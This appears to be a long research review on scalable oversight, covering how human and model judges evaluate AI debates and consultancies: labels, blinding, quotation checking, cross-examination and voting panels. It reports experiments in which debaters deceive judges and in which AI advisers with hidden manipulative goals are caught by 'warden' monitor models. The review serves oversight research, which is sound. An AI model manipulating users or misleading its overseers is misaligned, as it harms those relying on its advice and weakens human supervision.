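Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label,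 which is within the margin of error of nearly 2 points. The AI label and no label differed by only 0.1 points, and readers thought the message was about equally accurate in all three cases.

A small penalty for AI authorship is still possible. Among readers who believed the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human labels was 1.8 points (p = 0.063), and older readers responded more negatively to the AI label. The researchers also chose policies that few people hold firm views on, and checked the messages for factual errors.

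Two later experiments on conversations with AI systems found that labels had equally little effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect, but the judge of a debate already knows this about both sides. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people and found that a plain AI label did not change what they thought of the system. Stronger warnings made it seem less objective but did little to stop people from following its advice.

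Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since a reader can give an argument a low rating and still be persuaded by it. If so, an author's name may matter less when judges decide which answer is right than when they decide who argued better.

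These experiments may also understate how much names matter in a debate. The readers studied by Gallegos and colleagues each saw a single message, whereas the judge of a debate between a person and a model sees messages from both. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Labeling a profile as AI-written lowered readers' trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The same paper reports that items without a warning gain credibility when other items carry one. Labeling just one debater as an AI could therefore help its opponent.

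*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels naming a comment's source biased people's judgments of fallacies more than models' judgments. Hiding the author may therefore matter more with a human judge, but people may not welcome it. When asked which kind of source they preferred, participants ranked comments with no stated source last, below those labeled as AI-written.

### When the author's identity is useful

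In most debate experiments, both debaters are copies of one model and the experimenter assigns their sides, so knowing who wrote an argument doesn't help the judge decide which answer is right. If a model chooses its own answer, its track record is evidence about whether that answer is right, but the judge can't use that evidence if the model's choice is hidden.

Suppose a model picks the right answer 90% of the time and defends its choice against a critic, and the debate produces evidence that is three times as likely if that answer is wrong as if it is right. A judge who doesn't know which answer the model picked starts at 50% confidence in it, ends at 25%, and rejects it. If the judge knows the model's pick and its record, they start at 90% (odds of 9:1), end at 75% (3:1), and accept it.

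But a judge who knows the model's record may stop weighing the arguments. Jain and colleagues found that people relied on an AI system too much when they could see its verdict. A supervisor could avoid this by collecting the judge's verdict and confidence without revealing the model's choice, then combining them with the model's record as above. This works only if the judge's confidence is well calibrated and the model's record comes from similar questions.

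### Which side has the right answer

An experiment overstates judges' ability if something other than the arguments gives the right answer away. Khan and colleagues tried giving advice on how to deceive to the debater defending the wrong answer. Judges became more accurate, but usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong. The procedure would also be useless on a question nobody can answer, because nobody would know which debater to advise. The researchers therefore gave both debaters the same instructions, apart from the answer to defend.

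Smaller clues can also reveal which debater is defending the wrong answer. When debaters revised their drafts in response to criticism, that debater was more likely to mention the critique in its argument, so the researchers discarded any draft that contained the word "critique".

In consultancy, judges could also use counting to work out who was lying. If a judge knew that exactly five of ten consultants would defend the wrong answer, then after believing the first five, the judge would have to reject the rest, whatever they said. Khan and colleagues avoided this by choosing each consultant's side at random, independently of the others.

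As a result, some judges met more honest consultants than others did. A judge might be right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 50% with dishonest ones. That judge's overall accuracy would average 77% with eight honest consultants and four dishonest ones, but 63% with four honest and eight dishonest. The researchers therefore calculated each judge's accuracy separately for the two kinds of consultant and averaged the results, which gives 70% in both cases.

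A model's own opinion may also affect how well it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, then had them debate 145 of these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. Debaters won more often when they defended the view they had given earlier. Models may argue more persuasively for views they hold, and hiding the assigned side from the judge would not prevent this. Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions and favored arguments for them, since it chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing.

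In a separate test, GPT-5-chat compared arguments that each model had written for and against its own view, without being told which was which. It generally judged the arguments against the model's own view to be clearer, more relevant and better supported. This counts against the idea that models write better when they argue for their own view.

### What the debaters know about the judge

Information about the judge can also help the debaters. In the same experiment, Carro and colleagues told each model that the judge was a person likely to disagree with its view, and let it choose which side to defend. Models abandoned their view far more often than when told nothing about the judge. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether this would make verdicts less accurate.

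A debater who is assigned a side can't switch to the judge's side but can still choose arguments to suit the judge. Tailoring arguments this way is harder when the debaters aren't told what the judge believes, as in Carro and colleagues' later study of little-known technologies.

### Other judges' verdicts

Judges who know what others have decided may follow them, and several people can then repeat one person's mistake. The usual protection is to have each judge record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

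In Carro and colleagues' study of little-known technologies, judges then discussed the question in panels. In panels that were not diverse, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even when those who were right had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the reverse pattern.

A transcript can also reveal a verdict by accident. Khan and colleagues wanted to train a model judge on debates from a study by Michael and colleagues, in which human judges had asked the debaters questions. They removed the last question from each transcript because judges often said in it which answer they were leaning toward. In Khan and colleagues' own debates, GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated when the transcript included a human judge's questions, and they thought access to those questions was probably the reason. Anyone who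 reuses such a transcript with a second judge should remove the first judge's comments, although this may make the debaters' replies hard to follow.

### Speaking order

Debaters can write their arguments sequentially or simultaneously. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before writing. Over three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's arguments, while the first speaker can answer only two of the second's. In a simultaneous debate, both have seen only the earlier rounds when they write, so each can answer two of the other's arguments.

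In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues tested sequential debates between every pairing of their four models. Each pairing debated 290 times, with each model speaking first in half of the debates. In all but one pairing, the second speaker won significantly more than the half expected if order made no difference. The advantage may have come from the extra reply, from having the last word, or from both. The judge was a model, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be with people.

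Simultaneous turns remove the extra reply, but one argument must still come first on the page. Because neither argument in a round answers the other, the experimenter can swap them and the transcript still makes sense. Carro and colleagues did this in their later study, producing 200 debates from 100 pairs of claims. In a sequential debate, swapping the arguments would put a reply before the argument it answers, so the experimenter has to run the debate again with the other side speaking first. With simultaneous turns, however, neither side can answer anything new its opponent says in the last round.

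In the story experiment, Khan and colleagues generated a new debate for each human judge and randomized the order of the answers. Order had little effect on people who read a debate, about as little as on GPT-4-Turbo. It had a larger effect on people who saw only the question and the two answers, who may have chosen by position because they had no arguments to consider. The comparison is rough, since those people answered a different and smaller set of questions, but it suggests that order matters most when the arguments leave a judge undecided.

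An example shows what balancing the order does. A judge is right 80% of the time when the right answer comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. An experimenter who always put the right answer first would report 80% accuracy. Putting it first in half the debates gives the true average of 70%, and comparing the halves reveals an order effect of 20 points. In 100 such debates, the verdicts would be:

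| | Judge picks the first answer | Judge picks the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer comes first (50 debates) | 40 right | 10 wrong |
| Right answer comes second (50 debates) | 20 wrong | 30 right |

Balancing the order of the answers removes the bias from the average but not from any single verdict. The judge is right in 40 of the 60 verdicts for the first answer (67%) and 30 of the 40 for the second (75%). A supervisor with only one verdict should therefore trust it more if it goes against the judge's usual preference for the first answer.

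To correct a single verdict, someone has to judge the debate in both orders. A model can read the debate twice with no memory of the first reading, but a person would remember it, so a second person has to read the other version. If two people with the accuracy in the example made their errors independently, they would agree on 56% of debates and be right in 86% of those. The other 44% would have to be decided another way. In practice, a hard question would often mislead both people, so they would be right less often when they agreed.

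### Length

Word limits keep a debater, or a whole format, from gaining an advantage by giving the judge more to read. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per round and a consultant, who argues alone, 300, so that debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit.

Before they introduced this rule, debate may have been winning in their practice experiments with people because its transcripts were longer. When they tested the rule on 16 questions, people still judged debates more accurately than consultancies, so the difference in length can't explain all of debate's advantage.

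But when whole transcripts are the same length, a consultant gets 900 words to defend one answer, while each debater gets 450. This rule is right for comparing what judges learn from the same amount of reading. To test whether an opponent protects the judge from an equally long case for the wrong answer, an experimenter would have to give each debater the same word limit as a consultant.

The researchers asked debaters for 100 words but accepted anything from 70 to 150, so one argument could be twice as long as the other. They generated spare drafts to replace those outside the range, and shortened drafts if too few were the right length. GPT-4-Turbo, the debater in the main human test, usually stayed close to 100 words.

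In another practice experiment, people judged debates with either short arguments of 80 to 110 words or long ones of 300 to 350. Across all the practice experiments and the main test, judges' accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, which suggests that length made little difference. Because both debaters had the same limit, this doesn't show what happens when one side writes more. In an earlier survey, 56% of the judges had said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% had said length made no difference.

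The best word limit also depends on who is reading. Carro and colleagues allowed 200 words per turn in their 2025 debates, which a model judged, but only 100 in the later study, to hold people's attention. Even with a word limit, a debater could gain by fitting more claims into the same number of words if the number of claims persuades people, as the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest.

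### Style

A supervisor could try to keep judges from favoring confident or polished prose by having another model rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style. To test this, researchers could give some people the original debates and others the rewritten ones, on questions with known answers, and compare the two groups' accuracy.

They would also have to check that the rewriting kept the meaning. In the footbridge debate, a rewriter might turn "the engineer thought the pier could be repaired" into "the pier could be repaired", which presents an opinion as fact and helps the budget side. A rewriter might also fix a muddled argument that the judge had good reason to distrust. Quotations would have to stay unchanged so that the judge could still check them against the source.

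A more drastic change is to remove the debaters' arguments and leave only the quotations. This made Khan and colleagues' model judge more accurate, because the arguments had helped the side defending the wrong answer more than the side defending the right one. The researchers kept the arguments anyway, since people find them more natural to read. Removing them would also make it hard for a debater to explain why a quotation is misleading, and someone writing a synthesis would need that explanation.

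Style can also undo the blinding of authorship. In *Label Over Logic?*, some participants rejected the label on a comment because the writing didn't match their idea of how people or AI systems write. But readers often guess wrong. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no author for their GPT-4o messages, 39% of readers thought a person had written them, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Judges who don't know the author may therefore favor one side because of a mistaken guess. People who judge many debates might learn to recognize particular models, and their verdicts would then no longer be blind. Asking judges afterward who they thought wrote each side would show how often they guess wrong and how often they recognize the author.

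Even a perfect rewrite would leave some arguments easier to follow than others. A flood that damages a bridge is a simple story in any style. If the real cause had been a budget dispute spread over three council meetings, the side arguing for it would have needed a longer, more complicated explanation, and the judge might have found the flood more convincing just because it was simpler.

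## Verified quotations, questions and structured rationales

Blinding and word limits remove things that might bias a judge. Supervisors can also give judges things that might help, such as software-checked quotations, answers to questions, warnings from another model, or a set form for recording reasons. Researchers have tested most of these aids on choices between answers or courses of action. The set form comes closest to a written synthesis, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes a synthesis more accurate.

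### What a quotation checker confirms

In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, a program checked only the quotations that debaters had marked, and ignored punctuation and capitalization when matching them. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Debaters also saw the labels, and were instructed to point out when an opponent offered no quotations.

The program checks only that the quoted words appear in the story, not what they mean in context. Suppose the council minutes in the footbridge debate say that "the treasurer denied that the council had run out of money". The budget side could quote only "the council had run out of money", and the program would mark it as verified. In a debate, the flood side can quote the rest of the sentence, but a consultant arguing for the budget would leave it out. Showing the judge a few lines on either side of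 each quotation would be an easy safeguard.

The labels also help only if the judge pays attention to them. The researchers tested this with the model judge by changing the labels on one side's quotations and asking for a new verdict. With their first instructions, the judge was about equally accurate whether or not the quotations carried the verified label. After they rewrote the instructions, accuracy was high when they marked the wrong side's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the right side's, which shows that the judge was now using the labels. They did not run this test on people. Most of the human judges they surveyed said they relied mainly on quotations, but that doesn't show how they treated the yellow ones.

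Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo as a judge with quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. It did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, which made it easier for the side defending the wrong answer to lie about the story. The ranking was the same in debate and consultancy. Reading the arguments might harm people's judgment less than it harmed GPT-4-Turbo's, since dishonest consultants misled people less often.

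Other subjects would need other checks. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics, and they note that some of a model's knowledge has no source it could easily cite. A program could check the quotations in a written synthesis by matching their words against the source, but much of a synthesis is paraphrase, which this method can't check.

### Questions from the judge

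Judges who can't see the source can ask the debaters about it, but in the human test, those who could ask questions after each of the first two rounds did no better than people who read a finished debate. When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions instead, model judges became less accurate.

In consultancy, the researchers found no significant difference between people who asked their own questions and people who read a consultant's answers to questions from GPT-4-Turbo. More rounds of questioning did help model judges, because consultants defending the wrong answer became less persuasive. Those defending the right answer also became less persuasive, but overall accuracy still rose.

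Judges' questions may have failed to help in debates because judges didn't know what to ask for. Debaters ignoring a judge's question contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts, far fewer than poor choice of evidence did. An opposing debater, by contrast, has read the source and knows which question would most weaken the other side's case.

### Cross-examination by the opponent

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a debate format they developed at OpenAI in late 2019, in which the opponent asks the questions. People served as both debaters and judges. They debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

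Ordinary written debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team then made the debaters choose one claim and spend the next round on it alone. This showed that a debater can't define an unfamiliar idea precisely in 250 characters, which let the dishonest side later claim to have meant whatever suited it.

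In the footbridge debate, the budget side might write that "the council had no money for the bridge". If the flood side then quoted the February minutes, showing that the maintenance budget had been restored, the budget side could reply that it meant money for a major repair, and the judge would have trouble proving otherwise.

Cross-examination prevents this by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The flood side asks the copy whether "no money" refers to maintenance or to major repairs. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't fit its answer to later arguments. If it answers "maintenance", the February minutes refute the claim, and the flood side can show the judge that answer if its opponent changes the meaning.

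The rules allow a debater to ask its opponent the same question roughly ten times and show the judge any one of the answers. A dishonest debater therefore risks contradicting itself unless it settles every detail of its story in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges a debater chooses to quote.

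In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what two perfect debaters can help a judge settle, from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues also thought it helped in practice, but this was based on their impressions from testing their own rules, mostly on members of their team, rather than on measured accuracy. Cross-examination also doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater doesn't know which step to ask about.

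People can't be copied, so the researchers designed a version for two teams of two. Models are much easier to copy, but Khan and colleagues did not use the method. Their debaters had seen the debate so far when they answered the judge's questions, so they could fit their answers to it. The result therefore shows that questions from an uninformed judge added nothing, but leaves open whether questions from an informed opponent would.

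### Narrowing a dispute to its crux

Debaters might also help a judge by working out together where they disagree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models begin with different answers to a question. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which is the premise, inference or smaller question on which the dispute depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the verdict.

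The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two models was right at first. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Without help, they were right less than 20% of the time on average. No people took part. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Models that disagreed | Stronger model alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
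|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

On average, disagreement resolution was 12.9 points better than debate but slightly worse than always accepting the stronger model's answer, which it beat only with the second pair. Debate did no better than picking one of the two models at random, which would be right half the time on these questions.

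The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had little effect on the result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases and almost never caught an error the models shared. The procedure was therefore closer to automated synthesis by discussion than to a judge checking the decisive point in a dispute. On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 alone was right 64% of the time, but verdicts after its discussions with GPT-4o were right only about 38% of the time.

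The models' stated confidence would not have revealed these errors. The researchers counted "high" as 75%, so an answer given with "high" confidence would have a squared error of about 0.06 if it was right and 0.56 if it was wrong. GLM-4.6 averaged about 0.07 when it kept or adopted the right answer and 0.54 when it kept or adopted a wrong one, so its stated confidence must have been "high" nearly every time in both cases.

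Disagreement resolution helped the weakest model judges most, while stronger ones did about 3 points better with debate. Human judges might respond differently. The protocol assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. If one is trying to mislead, an agreement may hide evidence that an opponent would have produced.

A supervisor could still have the models look for the crux of their disagreement without asking them to agree. In the footbridge debate, the crux might be whether the council could pay for a repair in March, and the judge could then read only the minutes relevant to that question. A list of what both sides accept, followed by the question that still divides them, would also be a better starting point for a synthesis than a transcript in which each side repeats its case.

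### A third model that warns the reader

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of help on people. Each of 120 participants made four decisions after talking to an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund.

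For some participants, a second model called a warden, weaker than the adviser, read the conversation as it happened. After each of the adviser's messages, it could send the participant a private warning, but it couldn't block or change what the adviser wrote.

Manipulative advisers got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but in the hiring scenario it was 19 points and not statistically significant. Wardens also raised false alarms, and people followed honest advisers to the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring scenario, for example, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the participant.

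Whether a warden improves decisions depends on how common manipulation is. In 100 decisions where half the advisers are manipulative, as in the experiment, these rates imply that a warden would prevent about 17 bad decisions and cause about 4. If only 10 of the 100 advisers were manipulative, it would prevent 3.5 and cause 7.7. It would prevent as many as it caused if about one adviser in five were manipulative. These comparisons treat every mistake as equally harmful, although some false alarms did little harm. In the file scenario, for example, users mostly responded to them by offering narrower access instead of refusing.

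The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which models took the participants' place. Wardens no more capable than the model they were protecting reduced manipulators' success from 34.7% to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. Instructing the target model to be skeptical worked better than some wardens and worse than others. The experiment with people did not include this comparison, so a general warning might have produced part of the wardens' effect.

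These conversations resemble consultancies more than debates, because the only other participant was the warden. A debate opponent already has a reason to expose manipulation, but also a reason to allege it falsely. A warden has no side to defend, so it might be easier to believe. A warden could be useful in debates like those of Liu and colleagues, where most readers failed to identify the manipulative side. But it might also warn about both sides equally, which wouldn't help the judge, or share the judge's biases.

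### A set form for the judge's reasons

The remaining aids concern what the judge writes. A structured rationale asks for the same parts in the same order every time. For the footbridge debate, a judge might write:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| First estimate | 50% that the flood closed the bridge, before reading the debate |
| Key claims | Flood side: the damaged pier made the bridge unsafe. Budget side: the council could not afford the repair. |
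| Evidence for each | Flood side: the engineer's March report. Budget side: the January minutes, which the February minutes supersede. |
| Strongest opposing point | The engineer thought the pier could be repaired. |
| What would change the verdict | A later minute showing that the council refused to pay for the repair |
| Final confidence | 80% that the flood closed the bridge |

The form makes it easier to see where judges disagree. This judge moved from even odds to 4:1, and so judged the evidence in the debate to be four times as likely if the flood was the cause as if it was not. A second judge who started at 20%, or odds of 1:4, and gave the debate the same weight would finish at 50%. The two final answers would differ only because the judges started with different beliefs. If the second judge had stayed at 20%, the supervisor would know that the two had read the evidence differently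 and could compare the claims each had marked as supported.

The entry on what would change the verdict also lets a supervisor with access to the records look for a later minute about the repair without reading the whole archive.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a complete form like this on arguments written by AI models. The studies of COVID-19 claims and little-known technologies collected a first answer from every judge, so they had no comparison group to show whether this step changed anyone's verdict. The case for the form therefore rests on older research into its separate parts.

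### What decision research says about the parts

Asking for a first estimate is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes a person think. Doctors use others, such as naming an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such steps reduced people's overreliance on an AI system's recommendations more than explaining the recommendations did. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and the steps mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

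A form that takes too much effort can make judges perform worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. The evidence on overreliance also applies more directly to consultancy, where a judge can go along with the only adviser, than to debate, where the judge has to reject one side.

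Writing down an estimate might also make the judge less likely to revise it. People's judgments tend to stay close to a number they have just considered, an effect called anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by an anchor after listing arguments against it. This suggests that judges should make a first estimate and then immediately write down a reason it might be wrong.

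The entry for the strongest opposing point uses the same idea, which psychologists call considering the opposite. Two experiments in the 1980s tested it on people who were assessing new evidence about social issues or checking their impressions of someone's personality. It reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair as possible did. It worked both when the experimenters asked for it directly and when they gave people material that made the opposite possibility more obvious. A debate already contains such material, so this entry may matter more in consultancy, where no opponent argues the other side.

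Listing claims and evidence has weaker support. Intelligence agencies teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list possible explanations in a table, mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favor the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the footbridge debate, the January minutes fit both explanations, because a neglected pier is also easier for a flood to damage. They should therefore count for little. The February minutes count against the budget explanation.

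Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this method or not. Those trained in it did not follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. A table can make analysts treat weak and strong evidence alike, and dividing a judgment into many small ones creates more chances for error, so supervisors shouldn't assume that a longer form makes judgments more reliable.

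Judges also need practice at stating their final confidence. While training their human judges, Khan and colleagues showed them a score designed to reward honest probabilities. Many judges misunderstood it and thought they would score best by always stating the highest possible confidence. The researchers removed the score and had the judges play a game that teaches calibration for an hour or two.

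A rationale may also help because the judge knows that someone will read it, but only under certain conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability makes people more self-critical only in "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms". In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability works best when people learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and those who have already committed to a choice tend to look for ways to defend it.

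A supervisor should therefore tell judges about the rationale before they read the debate, without saying which answer seems right. The supervisor can also hold judges responsible for being right, for reasoning well or for both, and the best choice depends on the task. When nobody can check the answer, the supervisor can assess only the reasoning.

### Reasons written after the verdict

A judge can decide on instinct and then fill in the form to match. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) showed how easily people do this. People looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most of these swaps went unnoticed, which psychologists call choice blindness. People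 explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

The experiment with faces shows that a person can give sincere, specific reasons that played no part in the decision. Choosing between two unfamiliar faces takes seconds, though, so a judge who has spent half an hour on a debate would be more likely to notice a swapped verdict. Models can do something similar. In Elasky and colleagues' programming tests, the model judge supported a wrong verdict with a table of checks.

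Collecting the entries one at a time and preventing later changes would stop a judge from rewriting early entries to fit the verdict, but the judge could still decide early and choose evidence to match. A better test is to change the evidence the judge called decisive. If many judges say they chose the flood because of the February minutes, the supervisor can give other judges the same debate without that quotation. If just as many choose the flood, the minutes probably weren't the reason. The relabeling test on GPT-4-Turbo used the same principle to check whether the judge was using the verified labels.

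Supervisors may still want to use written reasons to choose their judges. After a week of training, Khan and colleagues had their 30 recruits judge 24 questions without feedback. The researchers rated the quality of each person's explanations as high, medium or low and measured how often that person agreed with the others. They removed everyone with a low rating and everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement. The two measures ranked people similarly, and when the researchers later checked the answers, they found that agreement and accuracy ranked people very similarly too.

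This suggests that a supervisor without an answer key can identify good judges, at least when most recruits are right. If most of them made the same mistake, selecting for agreement would remove the few who had avoided it. The researchers also rated the explanations on writing quality, so the method could favor fluent judges over careful ones. Checking whether each explanation cites real evidence from the transcript would be slower but closer to what the supervisor needs.

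Written reasons were less useful for training a model. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. Training it on only the correct answers made it a more accurate judge, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning as well reduced its accuracy. The researchers think that weighing arguments is difficult for models, and that copying a person's reasoning prevented this one from learning to do it in its own way. The explanations may also have left out much of what led people to their verdicts. A result from one older model isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, but it suggests that reasons that look sensible to a reader won't necessarily teach a model to judge well.

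## Several judges: voting, discussion and mixed panels

A person who judges a debate alone may misread a quotation or overlook the detail that settles the question. Other judges can correct these mistakes if they don't make the same ones, so a supervisor might ask several people or models and combine their verdicts. Almost all the evidence on panels comes from tasks where judges choose between two answers.

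### Why a majority helps, and when it stops helping

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. That is the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, if independent judges are each better than chance, the probability that their majority is right approaches 100% as the panel grows.

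Real judges share some mistakes, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. The error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they all get exactly the same questions wrong. One way to calculate the correlation's effect is the beta-binomial model, in which the share of judges who would get a question right, q, varies from question to question. The average of q is still 70%, and the more q varies, the higher the correlation.

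For any one question, a majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. The panel's accuracy is the average of this over all questions. At a correlation of 0.5, q² averages 0.595 and q³ averages 0.5355, which gives

3 × 0.595 − 2 × 0.5355 = 0.714

The panel's accuracy is therefore 71.4%, barely better than one judge's. The table extends the calculation to larger panels.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 7 judges | Unlimited judges |
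|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 87.4% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Even at a correlation of 0.2, seven judges do slightly worse than three independent ones. Adding judges reduces the effect of individual slips, but it also makes a misconception shared by most judges more likely to win. If only 40% of judges would get a question right, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and a larger panel does worse still.

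### Pooling people's verdicts on the story debates

Khan and colleagues had between four and eight human verdicts on each question under each protocol, so they could test what would have happened if the judges had voted. They compared four rules:

- Take the verdict of the most confident judge.
- Take the majority's answer.
- Add up the confidence given to each answer and take the higher total.
- Square the confidences before adding them, so that very confident judges count for more.

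The rules can give different answers. If one judge is 90% sure that the flood closed the footbridge and two are each 55% sure that the budget did, majority vote gives the budget. The squared rule gives the flood, by 0.81 to 0.61, and so does the most-confident rule.

All four rules improved accuracy under every protocol. The two that added up the judges' confidence did best, raising accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Weighting by confidence makes sense here because these judges were more often right when they were more confident. With only 47 questions, the difference between 95% and 98% is a single question.

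Khan and colleagues leave open whether voting mainly corrected the judges' errors or the debaters'. Each judge of a question read a newly generated debate, so a vote combined several debates as well as several readers. The debater defending the right answer might have missed the decisive quotation in one debate but found it in another. Having several people judge one transcript, and one person judge several transcripts of different questions, would help separate the two kinds of error.

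Repeated verdicts from one model helped less. Three votes from GPT-4-Turbo on each question raised accuracy in debates by about 4 points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancies, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Voting doesn't help when the model usually sides with a dishonest consultant, because most of its votes will be wrong.

### Voting on unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues also tested voting, using the people who had judged debates about little-known technologies. After the experiment, they sorted those who had separately read the same debate into 72 simulated panels of three.

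The groups' simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterward. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = .028 for the before-to-after increase under each method). Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any protocol tested with people, but it gave the right answer in only two more groups than simple majority voting did (47 versus 45).

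The 19-point rise compares the same groups before and after reading a debate, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having three judges instead of one. Carro and colleagues drew the groups from 324 people, who individually were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. Compared with that figure, a simple majority vote added about 4 points and a weighted vote about 7. With 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of vote beats a single judge.

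Voting also makes the debates look more effective than they were for individual group members, who gained 13 points from them. In most groups, the majority switched from the wrong answer to the right one, which can happen even if only some members change their minds.

### Discussion after the debate

People can also talk before they give a final verdict. In another of Carro and colleagues' experiments, two to four people read a debate, recorded their answers, and then discussed the question in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and participants did not have to agree.

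Before the discussion, 80 of the 127 people were right, and afterward 79 were. Six had changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. A supervisor who relied on that confidence would have trusted the verdicts more, even though they were no more accurate.

This seems to conflict with earlier research on crowds. Carro and colleagues modeled their discussions on an experiment reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018). In that experiment, combining people's answers after one minute of small-group discussion was more accurate than combining independent answers.

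The tasks may explain the difference. Navajas and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, where each group member may know something useful that the others don't. The debate judges had all read the same transcript and knew little about the topic, so they had few new facts to share. Discussion might help more if each judge read a different debate about the question, or a different part of the source.

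Crowd research also gives mixed evidence on whether people with strong beliefs should discuss them. According to Carro and colleagues' review, *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) found that social influence made people more accurate and less polarized. *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd* (2023) found that the effect of people's bias toward their own side depends on how strong the bias is, and that small groups are more likely than large ones to find the truth.

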